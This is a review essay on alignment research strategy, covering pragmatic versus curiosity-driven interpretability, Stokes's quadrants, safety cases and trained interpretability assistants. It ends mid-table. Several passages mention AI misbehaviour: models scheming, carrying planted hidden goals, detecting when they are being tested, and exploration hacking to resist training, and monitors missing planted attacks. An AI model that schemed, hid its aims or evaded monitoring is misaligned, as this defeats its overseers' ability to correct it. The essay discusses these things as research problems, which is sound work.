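The DeepMind team raises the objection that its own advice trades breakthroughs for quick wins. If a few unpredictable discoveries account for most of the value of basic science, a two-week limit may cut off the projects that matter most. The team replies, "We think this might be true!" It agrees that some of the field should follow curiosity, but its members disagree about how much priority this should have.

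The team's advice is for the marginal researcher, the next person to choose what to work on. Many researchers find curiosity-driven science most appealing, so the team expects the field to have more of it than its value justifies. The marginal researcher should therefore probably move towards pragmatic work.

Starting from an impact story can be good advice even if curiosity-driven work is the more valuable kind. Suppose *n* people follow curiosity and *m* people do pragmatic work, and the total value of their research is 2 log *n* + log *m*. With equal numbers, curiosity-driven work is worth twice as much. But each new person adds less than the one before, about 2/*n* for curiosity-driven work and 1/*m* for pragmatic work. If 80 people follow curiosity and 10 are pragmatic, the next person adds 0.025 by joining the 80 and 0.1 by joining the 10. If the numbers are 60 and 30, both choices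 add the same and the team's argument no longer applies.

These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to find. Charbel-Raphaël reported in 2023 that fourteen of the sixteen final projects at ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, were about interpretability, and that interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many people as other hackathons. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that pragmatic interpretability had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. Robert Wiblin says in his introduction to an interview with Nanda that mechanistic interpretability as a whole had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. These figures are consistent with the team's view that pragmatists are a minority, but they don't show how many of the other researchers were following curiosity. The team also finds it hard to tell whether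 ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

The argument also assumes that each new person adds less. If every curious researcher instead has a small, independent chance *p* of making a breakthrough, the chance that at least one of *n* researchers succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *np* as long as *np* is small. The eightieth researcher then adds almost as much as the first, and a crowded field is no reason to leave. The team's argument therefore requires that curious people crowd onto the same questions. The team's own experience supports this, since it came to think that sparse autoencoders were getting more of the field's effort than they deserved.

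### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a May 2026 paper by Hadas Orgad and colleagues, suggests another reason the field might have too little practical work. Journals and conferences accept interpretability papers for new methods without requiring any application, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. The paper proposes changing how the field evaluates research.

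Orgad and colleagues define interpretability research as actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. An action here is a decision someone would not have made without the insight. They rate actionability on two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely the research specifies the action, from a remark that the results "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. *Validation* is how much evidence there is that the action does any good.

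Research can be concrete without being validated, as when someone proposes a specific way to improve training but never tries it. Some influential research rates low on both concreteness and validation. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described certain layers of a language model as a kind of memory, without recommending any action. Other researchers later used the idea to develop methods for editing what a model has learned, which rate high on both. Orgad and colleagues call such exploratory work imperative. Their example also supports Ngo's view, because a reviewer in 2021 who looked only at concreteness and validation would have seen little value in the original work.

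The paper ends with a checklist for researchers:

1. Define a specific problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
2. Identify who would act on the results, such as developers, doctors or policymakers.
3. Propose concrete actions.
4. Carry out the proposed action where possible, and show what effect it has.
5. Test it in realistic settings, including large models and data that nobody made up for the experiment.
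6. Measure whether it beats standard methods such as prompting, works across different models and settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact, and gives its intended audience a useful explanation.

The comparison with standard methods is probably the most demanding item. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers are often "grading on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with each other. A new method can win such a comparison even if a developer would get better results by rewriting the prompt.

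They also reply to three doubts about their standard. They do not disagree with Bau's defence of curiosity, and say they want a yardstick and do not expect all work to be actionable immediately. This is reasonable, but it does not settle how a reviewer should treat a good exploratory paper that scores badly. They want the field to reward actionable work, so a low score would presumably count against such a paper.

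Other critics say that safety should be the only goal, and that using interpretability to improve a model's performance may make AI more dangerous. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader standard that includes safety and performance. This is a serious limitation for alignment, because research can meet their standard without any story about how it would reduce the risks from AI. For example, they count the use of induction heads to design better networks as a success, whereas Charbel-Raphaël listed it among the harms.

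The remaining doubt is whether interpretability can be actionable at all. They concede that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that they beat the alternatives, but think it is too early to give up on a field whose objects of study have existed in their current form for about five years. Someone who still hopes to reverse-engineer whole networks could ask for patience for the same reason.

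### Whether the task replaces understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, also from May 2026, objects to combining the two aims. It describes two scoreboards, one for whether researchers learned something real about how a model works and one for whether they improved a chosen result, such as how often the model deceives people. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to keep both. The essay predicts that only the second will survive, because everyone can easily see an improved number, and people will stop asking separately whether researchers understood anything. It recommends committing to either understanding the model or improving the metric. In Stokes's terms, researchers would have to choose between Bohr and Edison.

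Some people would not mind if research were no longer judged by the understanding it produces. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes the view that AI is a branch of engineering, and that concrete results guide engineers better than anything as nebulous as understanding. But the DeepMind team does value understanding, so it needs to answer the concern that this standard would be lost.

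The team says that a proxy task can itself measure understanding. Discovering a hidden goal that someone else trained into a model tests whether researchers can tell what is going on inside it. Researchers can also use their explanation to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively, and then make the change. The team says that researchers who contribute a method must compare it with simpler methods, but those who contribute an explanation of something that matters for safety mainly need to show that it makes correct, nontrivial predictions. The explanation doesn't have to outperform prompting, which the essay expects interpretability to fail to do.

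This shows that a measured task need not replace understanding. It may still do so in practice, partly because people can often succeed at a task without understanding much. In the hidden-goal exercise, for example, the researchers received a set of training documents, a small fraction of which were obviously suspicious, and the DeepMind team notes that some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search through the documents. A better test of understanding would rule out such shortcuts, but knowing which shortcuts exist takes some understanding of the model.

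The exemption for explanations may also be rarely used. The team thinks that most of interpretability's contributions to safety are about methods, because today's models differ too much from future ones for most facts about them to be directly useful. Most projects would therefore still have to compete with simpler methods. The team also wants to judge ambitious reverse-engineering by its practical results on tasks, so a project that explained a great deal about a current model but produced no such results would be hard to justify. The essay would be wrong in practice if the team regularly continued such projects because of what they had explained.

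## The view that alignment needs use-inspired basic research

Researchers who explicitly apply Stokes's scheme to alignment reject the choice between pure basic research, like Bohr's, and pure applied research, like Edison's. They want people solving practical problems to keep asking why their solutions work, and people trying to understand AI to study problems whose answers somebody needs. This choice still divides the field. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno say they designed their programme to encourage debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* linked the split partly to open questions about what would count as success in interpretability.

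### Solutions with known limits

*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, borrows its parallel with basic and applied science from innovation economics, the study of how technology advances. Its stated hope is that research aimed at both understanding and practical use will produce solutions that generalise, and that people will know where each solution should and shouldn't work.

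One of these benefits can occur without the other. A fix may keep working on new models without anyone knowing why, and a fix that works only in a few settings may be safe to use if developers know which settings those are. Pasteur's treatment for wine shows how understanding why a fix works can reveal its limits. He heated wine because he had found that microbes spoiled it. A winemaker who knew only that heating had worked last year couldn't predict when it would fail. If she also knew about the microbes, she could expect the wine to spoil if new ones got in after heating, so she would keep the bottles sealed.

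A developer can stop a model from detecting tests by subtracting a direction from its internal activity. Like the winemaker who knows only that heating worked, she then knows only that the model's behaviour changed on the tests she ran. If she also knew how the model detects tests, she could say which other clues it might still use.

The claim about limits could be tested fairly directly. Before a new model comes out, one group would study why its fix works, and another would tune its fix by trial and error. Both would write down where they expect their fix to fail, and someone else would test the fixes on the new model. If the first group predicted failures no better than the second, its understanding would have added little, even if its fix worked well. The testers would also have to account for the extra time the first group took.

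The paper recommends that basic and applied researchers both move towards use-inspired basic research, arguing that both would innovate faster. For an applied researcher, this presumably means continuing to study a problem after finding a fix. For someone like Gao, it would mean choosing different things to explain. The circuit for closing quotation marks is a success by the standard of his essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, but a researcher in Pasteur's quadrant would look for a circuit that matters to a safety problem, even if it were harder to isolate.

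Faster innovation is a doubtful goal for alignment, though, since some of it would make models more powerful. The paper's stated aim is to serve AI safety "and other socially beneficial goals", which leaves researchers to decide what to do when a discovery would advance one goal and set back another.

Other papers call for combining theory and use but disagree about what is missing. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* observes that explanations rarely influence real work, and blames unclear problems and vague evaluation standards. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* puts more of the blame on incentives. It argues that demonstrating an application holds a method to a higher standard because it provides evidence that the finding is real. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* compares AI researchers who say they don't need theory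 to epidemiologists who say they don't need genetics, but it also calls for fewer toy problems. If the paper on foundations is right, telling researchers to look for applications will not help much until they agree on what makes an explanation good.

### The safety case as the use

The ICML paper lets researchers choose their own practical problems. Lucas Teixeira and colleagues, who also build on Stokes, propose one practical goal for basic research on AI, which is to contribute to a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

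Their model is nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects the designers of a new reactor to show that it would suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Nobody can run a reactor for that long to find out, so engineers calculate the figure. They list the events that could start an accident, work out what else would have to go wrong after each one, and add up the results:

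*F* = Σ *f*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is how many times a year event *i* happens, and *p*ᵢ is the chance that the safeguards then fail and the core is damaged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and that each of two backup pumps fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, this accident adds one in ten million to the yearly figure. If they share a power supply and always fail together, it adds one in 100,000, a hundred times as much. Engineers can tell which figure is closer because they know how pumps, power supplies and reactor cores work.

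AI developers have no comparable science. They can list ways a model might cause a catastrophe and the monitors that should stop it, but they can't calculate how often the monitors would fail, or whether two monitors would miss the same thing. Teixeira and colleagues therefore think nobody can yet make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and that basic researchers should work on the missing parts. *Safety Cases Explained* likewise recommends sketching a safety case to find its gaps and assumptions, and using these to decide what to study.

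*Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* quotes a person who came to think that developers will need a diverse society of AI models whose misalignment problems are not correlated. Few people were working on the idea, and this person would not have been either without considering how to make a comprehensive safety case. It is only an anecdote, but it is the right kind of evidence for this view, because the need for a safety case changed which question someone took up.

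The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried the approach on a larger scale. Its *Safety cases at AISI* announced plans to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than existing ones. It said that existing models lacked the capabilities to cause certain severe harms, such as irreversible loss of human control, so developers could argue for safety just by measuring what the models could do. For more capable models, developers need to explain why the models would not cause such harms even though they could.

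*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how AISI's alignment team breaks a broad safety claim into smaller problems that people can work on in parallel. The team evaluates solutions with mathematical proofs and experiments. The problems include debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge, and exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviours during training so that training cannot reinforce them.

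This team's work is a good place to check the proposal. An observer could take an early sketch of a safety case, see which of its gaps led researchers to projects they would not have pursued otherwise, and ask whether the results changed the sketch. The check matters because Teixeira and colleagues allow basic researchers to follow an idea well away from the safety case, and after a few years such a project would be hard to tell from pure basic research.

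### Whether a safety case requires understanding

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, also quoted in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, thinks writing safety cases would harm researchers' judgement by getting them into the habit of arguing that a model is safe. He expects safety cases to have little effect on AI companies, especially the less responsible ones. In a January 2025 post, listed on the page *AI Safety Cases*, he argues that companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if advanced AI arrives soon. Researchers could still take their questions from a safety case that no company writes, but then no company would be waiting for the answers.

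*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws on established safety engineering methods to criticise how alignment researchers understand safety cases and why they want them. If the criticism is right, the gaps they find in their safety case sketches may be the wrong ones to fill.

A more basic difficulty is that a company might produce a safety case without understanding its system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) says that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its writers understood the system. It argues that this is changing because companies are under pressure to release systems quickly and because AI can generate documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them. If regulators accepted such documents, companies would have no reason to wait for basic research.

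Barrett and colleagues propose that the people who decide whether to deploy a system should also have to demonstrate their understanding. They would have to explain the safety argument, reason with it, make predictions, challenge it and revise it, and do the same for the system in its setting, the decision, and how they framed the decision. They would also record what they did not understand and whether it mattered, which partly addresses Greenblatt's worry.

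This standard does not require complete understanding. Barrett and colleagues borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a "felicitous falsehood", a simplification that is true enough for its purpose. Reactor engineers do not model every atom, and a developer might not need to reverse-engineer a whole network, as Gao hopes to do. But she would need basic research to justify her simplified account of the model, and that research would have a definite stopping point.

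Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that was deciding whether to let an AI coding agent write software for its robots. They considered the risk that the agent might be scheming. Asking whether they understood enough led them to change the system, the safety argument and the decision. They also devised tests for decision-makers but had no one take them, so the trial gives no evidence about whether real executives would pass or make better decisions.

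### Getting disciplines to trade

A safety case would need people who rarely work together. Teixeira and colleagues borrow the idea of a trading zone from the historian of science Peter Galison, who used it for places where groups with different methods exchange results without adopting each other's standards. For example, theoretical physicists and radio engineers worked together on transmitters during the Second World War, though the physicists saw an application of electromagnetic theory where the engineers saw a device with inputs and outputs. The engineers got help with circuit design, and the physicists took the engineers' way of thinking back to particle physics.

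The transmitter was a boundary object, something several groups can work on while each understands it differently. Teixeira and colleagues think a safety case could be another. Policymakers would see a standard to write into law, applied researchers would see evaluations to run, and basic researchers would see a list of things nobody understands yet.

If a transmitter didn't work, both physicists and engineers would know, but the groups reading a safety case could disagree about what it means and never notice. A safety case would work better as a boundary object if it contained claims that can visibly fail, such as a prediction of how often a monitor will miss a planted attack.

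Teixeira and colleagues also sort basic research by what it would need before trading could start. They ask whether applied researchers can easily see its relevance, which they call legibility, and whether it is oriented towards AI safety. They consider much of mechanistic interpretability both legible and oriented, so it can trade already. Agent foundations is oriented but not legible, so it needs people to translate it for outsiders. Their example of a field that is neither is computational mechanics, a theory of how systems store the information needed to predict what comes next, before outsiders showed its relevance to interpretability. Researchers in such fields need someone to find them and introduce them to AI safety, and a poor introduction could lead them to make AI more powerful instead of safer.

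Orientation resembles Stokes's question about use, but legibility has no counterpart in his table. A good explainer could make a theory legible without changing it. Legibility is also a poor guide to whether research will help. Interpretability researchers have made the relevance of their work easy to see, but Charbel-Raphaël still rejected most of the reasons they gave for it.

Some of the same people have tried to create a trading zone. PrincInt, an organisation that builds collaborations in AI safety, held a workshop in April 2026 for physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers, and Teixeira gave the keynote. *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability*, the organiser's account of the week, describes some real exchanges. One speaker had used a particle physics method for finding rare signals to study unusual internal states in language models. Another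 had used a model of disordered magnets to predict how the success rate of attacks on a language model rises as the attacker makes more attempts.

Other parts of the workshop went less well. Some talks were entirely about physics or entirely about interpretability, many discussion sessions turned into seminars, and many participants knew only part of the safety literature. Many said they wanted to collaborate or change direction, but a better measure of success would be how many joint projects exist a year later and whether each group has used something it could not have produced alone. The workshop was about ambitious interpretability in general, so it tested whether these disciplines can benefit from each other's work, but not whether a safety case would help them do so.

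### Training an assistant to interpret models

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* offers a different way to reconcile the two camps, without relying on Stokes. The essay agrees with the DeepMind team that researchers need to measure their progress against a model's actual behaviour. It agrees with Gao that networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones, and that a good explanation has to make use of this. But it considers his project very indirect and possibly impossible, and would train an AI assistant to do the interpreting:

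1. Choose a task that an assistant can do well only by learning something important about a network's internal structure, such as predicting the result of an intervention.
2. Train the assistant on that task with a large amount of data.
3. Make what the assistant has learned available to people, either through its design or by rewarding it for good explanations.

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) built an assistant of this kind to interpret Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model. The assistant's encoder scores Llama's internal activity against 32,768 learned patterns, which the researchers call concepts. For each token, or fragment of text, it keeps only the 16 highest-scoring concepts. The decoder receives only those concepts and a question in ordinary English about Llama's behaviour. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to pass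 on concepts that would help with many different questions.

For training, Huang and colleagues cut passages from the web into three pieces of 16 tokens each. Llama read the beginning and the middle, the encoder compressed its activity on the middle, and the decoder had to predict the end. This needs no human labels, so it can be scaled up with more computing power. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as whether the user was married. They held out questions about age and gender for the test. With enough training, the assistant answered those questions about as well as a similar system that could read Llama's activity without a bottleneck.

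The bottleneck lets people inspect the basis of an answer. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it typically cites the user's safety, but the decoder cited legal liability. Huang and colleagues looked at the concepts behind the decoder's answer and found that some related to liability were active. Safety researchers want to find mismatches like this. But Llama could represent liability without refusing because of it. A stronger test would be to suppress those concepts and see whether Llama still refuses.

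The concepts can also be hard to interpret. In one example, Llama had been told that the user had "male-pattern genetic predispositions", and the relevant concepts had descriptions about the names Jeff and Luis. Someone who already knew the question was about gender could guess the connection, but it would be much harder to work out from the list alone.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* expects that a large enough assistant, trained on enough data, would understand the model completely. So far, the decoder's predictions have improved steadily with training, but the encoder's concepts stopped becoming much easier to interpret after about 100 million tokens, and sparse autoencoders that could use 50 concepts at a time overtook them. When Huang and colleagues trained other autoencoders to preserve the model's outputs instead of its internal activity, these levelled off too. The researchers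 suggest that this kind of task may be too easy to teach the encoder much more. If so, an assistant could become good at predicting a model while learning only part of how the model works.

Barrett and colleagues doubt plans to have AI solve AI safety unless human decision-makers come to understand the result. Even a complete understanding inside the assistant would not be enough for them. They suggest rewarding the assistant for how well people perform with its help. Researchers could check this by asking people to predict what a model will do in new situations, with and without the assistant. They would also allow another language model to stand in for the people, which would be cheaper but would not show whether humans understand.

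### Three different uses

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model is scheming. A researcher following the ICML paper would try to build a detector and study how it works until she could say when it would fail. If she started from a safety case instead, she would ask what the company needs to know before deploying the model, and might find that the detector matters less than whether two existing monitors would fail together. If she were training an assistant, scheming would be one of many things people could ask it about. She would need examples with known answers, so she would probably start with models in which someone had planted a hidden aim.

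These uses differ in how soon she could learn that she was wrong. She could test an assistant's answers within days, but an assistant that answers well about planted aims may not answer well about real ones. A deployment decision bears much more directly on safety, but a bad one may go unnoticed for years if the failure it allows is rare.

A commenter on the end-to-end essay proposes combining the assistant with a safety case. The commenter finds safety cases based on concept bottlenecks promising, for much the same reasons as those based on a model's written reasoning, and suggests testing them with prompts unlike those in training. But the comparison with written reasoning is imperfect. If a model can carry out a long plan only by writing it out, people can read the plan. In the system that Huang and colleagues built, Llama can still use information that the encoder has discarded, because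 the bottleneck is in the assistant. A safety case based on this assistant would therefore need separate evidence that the encoder keeps the signs of a dangerous plan.

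## The view that Stokes's scheme classifies research badly

Calling for use-inspired basic research helps only if people can identify it. Critics of Stokes's scheme doubt that they can, because the aims of a project change and the people behind it often want different things. In alignment, a further worry is that the scheme does not distinguish harmful uses from helpful ones.

### Research that changes its aims

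In his Roots of Progress essay on Stokes, Jason Crawford calls Stokes's two aims discovery and invention. He thinks that a project has only one of these aims at a time, and that Pasteur switched between them unusually readily. Pasteur's work on wine began as invention and turned into discovery, and by Crawford's account his work on livestock diseases went the other way. An inventor sometimes needs to make discoveries before the invention will work, and a scientist sometimes needs to invent something before she can make a discovery, as when Michelson built an interferometer to look for the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light.

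Crawford's main example in The Roots of Progress' *Shuttling between science and invention* is the transistor, a small amplifier that Bell Telephone Laboratories announced in 1948. He draws on Nelson's (1962) case study of the laboratory in *The Link Between Science and Invention*. The inventors wanted a device, but several times they had to stop engineering and improve their theory of how matter behaves before returning to it. Giving the whole project a single label would hide these shifts between engineering and science.

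If Crawford is right that a project has only one aim at a time, Stokes had no reason to replace the old spectrum from basic to applied research with a two-dimensional table. Suppose the table's two axes, understanding and use, each run from 0 to 1. A project is then always either at Bohr's corner, with 1 for understanding and 0 for use, or at Edison's, with 0 for understanding and 1 for use. A researcher who spends a share *p* of her time on discovery and the rest on use averages *p* for understanding and 1 − *p* for use. These averages all lie on the straight line between Bohr and Edison, which is the old spectrum. Nobody could reach Pasteur's corner, which has 1 for both.

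The table therefore needs single pieces of work that serve both aims. Pasteur's discovery that microbes spoil wine seems to qualify, since both winemakers and anyone with a theory of fermentation needed the answer. There could be similar experiments in alignment. If researchers test a detector of scheming on a new kind of model, a developer can learn from the result when to trust the detector, and the researchers can learn something about how it works.

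Washington State Magazine quotes Stokes's observation that Pasteur's problems became more applied as his studies became more fundamental. This suggests that Pasteur pursued use and understanding together, because if he had divided his time between them, one should have shrunk as the other grew. But Stokes was describing a whole career, so Pasteur could still have alternated between the two aims from week to week.

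A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Crawford's Roots of Progress essay thinks he should classify each step of a project rather than the whole sequence. The commenter argues that almost every advance has to go through an Edison phase before it becomes practical, so the classification should depend on whether the researcher had the application in mind when she began the fundamental part. The commenter thinks this matters most when she is asking for funding. This is a good defence of the table, but it makes the table less useful for describing a career or a field.

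### Cycles of discovery and invention

In *The Discovery-Invention Cycle*, Narayanamurti, Odumosu and Vinsel (2013) object that Stokes kept the words "basic" and "applied", and that he considered what motivates researchers but not what other people later do with their results. In *RIP*, a version of the paper for Issues in Science and Technology, they call this focus on motives at the time of the work a "critical liability". They would instead call research "invention" if it creates a tool, device or process for a particular purpose, and "discovery" if it creates new knowledge about the world. They then trace how discoveries and inventions each lead to more of both.

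Their example is a group of six Nobel Prizes in physics. In the 1950s and 1960s, Zhores Alferov and Herbert Kroemer worked on layered semiconductors, which made transistors faster and allowed lasers to work at practical temperatures. Horst Stormer and his collaborators combined these semiconductors with better ways of growing crystals to produce thin layers in which electrons moved very freely. Stormer and Daniel Tsui then found what looked like a particle with a third of an electron's charge, which Robert Laughlin explained as a new kind of quantum liquid. The research also led to high-frequency transistors for mobile phones.

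This illustrates well how knowledge moves in both directions. But all the examples are of work that won Nobel Prizes, so they cannot show how often an invention leads to no discovery. Narayanamurti and colleagues also want to evaluate research by what it makes possible later, which is little help to someone choosing a project now. They still have to classify each prize as discovery, invention or both before they can draw the cycle.

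In a later version, which Narayanamurti developed with the physicist Jeff Tsao, the cycle becomes a pair of equations. Narayanamurti (2022), in *Technoscientific Research*, uses *S* and *T* for existing science and technology, and adds a dot for the process that creates more of each:

Ṡ = *f*(*S*, *T*)

Ṫ = *g*(*S*, *T*)

New science and new technology each depend on both existing science and existing technology. The linear model leaves out technology's influence on science, but Stokes included it by treating the two as loosely coupled trajectories, either of which can influence the other.

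Stokes's scheme allows for movement between kinds of research, though the table does not show it. Narayanamurti and colleagues complain that he let science and technology mix only through use-inspired basic research, but Stokes said that such research was "often" the link. Klahr points out that in the book's diagram, pure basic research and pure applied research can each lead to more of the same or to work in Pasteur's quadrant, which can then lead back to either.

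The later model does add a distinction that Stokes did not make. Narayanamurti uses "research" for work that overturns what people expected and "development" for work that extends what they already believed, whether the work is science or engineering. He thinks this distinction matters far more than the one between science and engineering, because nobody can schedule a surprising result, and he concludes that funders should support people instead of projects. By his definition, a year spent improving sparse autoencoders' scores on standard measures would probably be development, even if the researchers' only aim was to understand neural networks.

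### Fermi's quadrant

Several people have tried to extend Stokes's table. Tsao et al. (2008) generalised it in *Galileo's stream*, and Robert Tijssen later proposed a model with three dimensions. In *Donald Stokes' Un-Named Quadrant*, a 2026 talk to physicists, Tsao proposed calling the unnamed cell Fermi's quadrant, after the nuclear physicist Enrico Fermi. It would hold research that puts existing knowledge to a new use, such as using nuclear physics to build an atom bomb. Tsao reads Pasteur's quadrant as the opposite, because Pasteur started from practical work on wine and ended up disproving the theory that life could arise spontaneously. Tsao argues that people often confuse the two, and that research policy now supports Fermi's kind almost exclusively, to the detriment of Pasteur's.

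The atom bomb does not belong in the same cell as Peterson's bird guide, because the people who built the bomb were certainly seeking a use. Tsao's examples make more sense in a table with different axes, which asks what a project starts from and what it produces. Bohr and Edison would then fill the other two cells:

| | **Produces knowledge** | **Produces a use** |
|---|---|---|
| **Starts from knowledge** | Bohr | Fermi |
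| **Starts from a use** | Pasteur | Edison |

Tsao's version is helpful for alignment because it shows whether a project goes from knowledge to use or from use to knowledge. Lindsey's group at Anthropic went from knowledge to use when it applied what it knew about models to steer one and stop it from noticing tests. Someone who saw that the steering worked and set out to learn why would be going from use to knowledge. Stokes's table could put both projects in Pasteur's quadrant. The disadvantage of Tsao's table is that nobody can fill in its columns until the project is over. A funder deciding whether to support a project knows only what it starts from and what the researcher hopes to produce, so the funder would again be classifying research partly by motive, as Stokes does.

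### Whose motive counts

Motives are hard to observe. *From Science Policy to Research Policy* describes a scientist who tests a steel pipe for leaks and insists that his work is basic, because the pipe might let him measure an effect that relativity theory predicts. Another scientist, who is extending the quantum theory of how electrons collide with atoms, may call her work applied because her results could help fusion engineers. Someone watching them work would probably classify both projects the other way.

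Their work is easier to classify if we ask what changes its course. The planned measurement determines how large a leak the first scientist can tolerate, so his purpose affects when he stops testing. If the second scientist would have calculated the same collisions without any fusion engineers, her work is pure basic research, whatever she calls it. But this test is harder to apply when several people influence a project and want different things from it.

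Chris Olah's interpretability research is an example. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes him as leading a team at OpenAI, after a period at Google Brain, and thinking a lot about AGI safety. In the comments under his own post on alignment research, Ngo said he was confident that Olah cared about alignment, but he could not tell whether Olah's motivation was 10 percent interest in neural networks and 90 percent concern for alignment, or the reverse, and he doubted that anyone could measure it. Under Stokes's scheme, Olah's research was use-inspired if his concern for safety led him to run different experiments, but pure basic research if he would have run the same ones out of fascination.

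OpenAI's reasons for the research may have differed from Olah's. If the company wanted tools for finding faults in its models and did not care whether anyone understood why the tools worked, Olah's research would be pure applied research when judged by the company's motive. It could also have changed cells when he moved from Google Brain to OpenAI, even if he had continued the same experiments.

Funders add another set of motives. Investors in an AI company may want a return, while a charity that paid for the same research might want to prevent a catastrophe. Both aims are practical, so either would put the research on the right-hand side of Stokes's table, even though the intended uses are very different. The experiments may well be the same whichever aim the funder has.

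The best reply is to specify whose motive one means and ask whether it changed the work. One can ignore investors who never influenced the team's choices, but the company's aims count if it told the team to study models it was about to release. Curiosity might have guided the experiments while the company's needs determined which models the team studied. This description does not put the project in one cell, but it explains how the project works better than a single label would.

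Hiring complicates this reply. Ngo says he would much rather an interpretability team hire someone who is fascinated by neural networks than someone who cares deeply about AI going well but doesn't find the networks very interesting. A laboratory that followed this advice to get useful results would be hiring for a practical purpose, but curiosity would then guide the new researcher's work. Her project would be pure basic research within a use-inspired programme.

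Another commenter disagreed with Ngo and wanted the team to hire the person who cared about AI going well. The commenter considered Olah's work approximately irrelevant to alignment and blamed his motivation. Many interpretability researchers would reject this harsh judgement. But if motives have such large effects, people should be able to find signs of them in the research itself, without guessing what the researcher feels.

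### Claiming the favoured cell

Since a project can fall in several cells, people can choose the one that suits them. Klahr quotes a claim that the learning sciences are "all carried out in Pasteur's Quadrant". He also quotes two management scholars who thought academics working in Bohr's or Edison's quadrant should probably not be in a professional school.

According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), Stokes's scheme inspired the US National Science Foundation to include "broader impacts" among its grant criteria in the early 2010s. Such criteria give applicants a reason to name a use for their research even if it changes none of their plans. In 2014, an assistant director of the foundation warned against abandoning pure basic research by forcing all basic research into Pasteur's quadrant.

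Ngo expects the same thing to happen in alignment if funders define the field by people's motives. He thinks the grants would go to people who had learned to say the right things. The commenter who proposed such a definition replied that it was meant as advice to researchers, and that funders should look at whether the proposed research seems useful for alignment, whatever the researcher's intentions.

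*From Science Policy to Research Policy* suggests that governments should ignore motives and ask who is likely to benefit. Public funding is appropriate if the public is the main intended beneficiary. Otherwise, the people who benefit should normally pay. This would distinguish a method for making one company's chatbot more accurate from a method that helps everyone find out whether a model is scheming, even if the same team developed both. But a single method might do both, and then the funder would have to predict which benefit will be larger.

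### Uses that can do harm

Stokes's table does not show whether a use is good. This matters a great deal in alignment, because methods that people develop for safety can also make models more capable. *Defining alignment research* lists several examples:

- Training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it more obedient, and also better at carrying out tasks coherently.
- Methods that help people supervise AI can catch misbehaviour, and can also produce better training data.
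- Interpretability lets researchers inspect how a model thinks, and also helps them get more capable behaviour out of it.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept its work on agent foundations secret because it thought the work could advance AI capabilities.

Doing research without any use in mind does not avoid the problem. When Ngo defended curiosity in his 2025 comment, another commenter agreed that it often drives important scientific work, but asked whether it had also "got humanity into its current mess". The commenter thought curiosity had been the main driver of AI progress until commercial incentives took over in recent years, and so hesitated to encourage even safety researchers to follow theirs. Safety researchers who weren't thinking strategically could do more harm than good, and it seemed hard to the commenter to think strategically while driven mainly by curiosity.

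Ngo replied that AI researchers in the first few decades had really been trying to understand cognition. He thought deep learning interrupted that effort because researchers began to optimise for results that were easier to measure. In Stokes's terms, this moves the blame from Bohr's quadrant to Edison's. Ngo admitted that it is easy to make history fit a theory afterwards, and he suggested checking whether researchers were slow to take up deep learning partly because critics said it gave no insight into cognition, as his account predicts. He suspected that they were but had not checked.

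Even if the check supported Ngo, it would not fully answer the objection. People who understood cognition well could probably have used that knowledge to build powerful AI, perhaps sooner. The commenter also argued that relying on virtues such as curiosity worked better when the world changed slowly and people had time to learn from their mistakes. Ngo answered that people are bad at reasoning carefully about consequences, and that humanity has solved many big problems without doing much of it. Their disagreement depends largely on whether people will be able to correct the mistakes they make with AI. If so, curious researchers can notice when their work is doing harm and change direction. Otherwise, somebody has to think about the possible harm beforehand.

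### Sorting research by its content

Ngo proposes defining alignment research by what it studies and how, so that nobody has to know the researcher's motives or predict each project's effects. He looks for two properties that he thinks make research valuable for preventing misalignment.

Most machine learning researchers try to improve models' average performance, but alignment researchers focus on the worst case. They worry about misbehaviour that may be very rare and may happen mainly when a model predicts that it won't be detected. Ngo compares this to computer security. Ideally every programmer would build secure software, but in practice this rarely happens unless security is some team's main priority.

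The other property is a scientific approach that studies cognition. Ngo borrows a distinction from psychology, where behaviourists studied only what people and animals did, and cognitivists also studied their minds. He thinks most machine learning researchers are still behaviourists. They study how training data affects behaviour, which works well for narrow tasks. But when a model behaves consistently across many tasks, he expects its behaviour to become hard to predict without knowing how it thinks.

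Together the two properties give a table, in which Ngo places typical examples:

| | **Average case** | **Pessimistic case** | **Worst case** |
|---|---|---|---|
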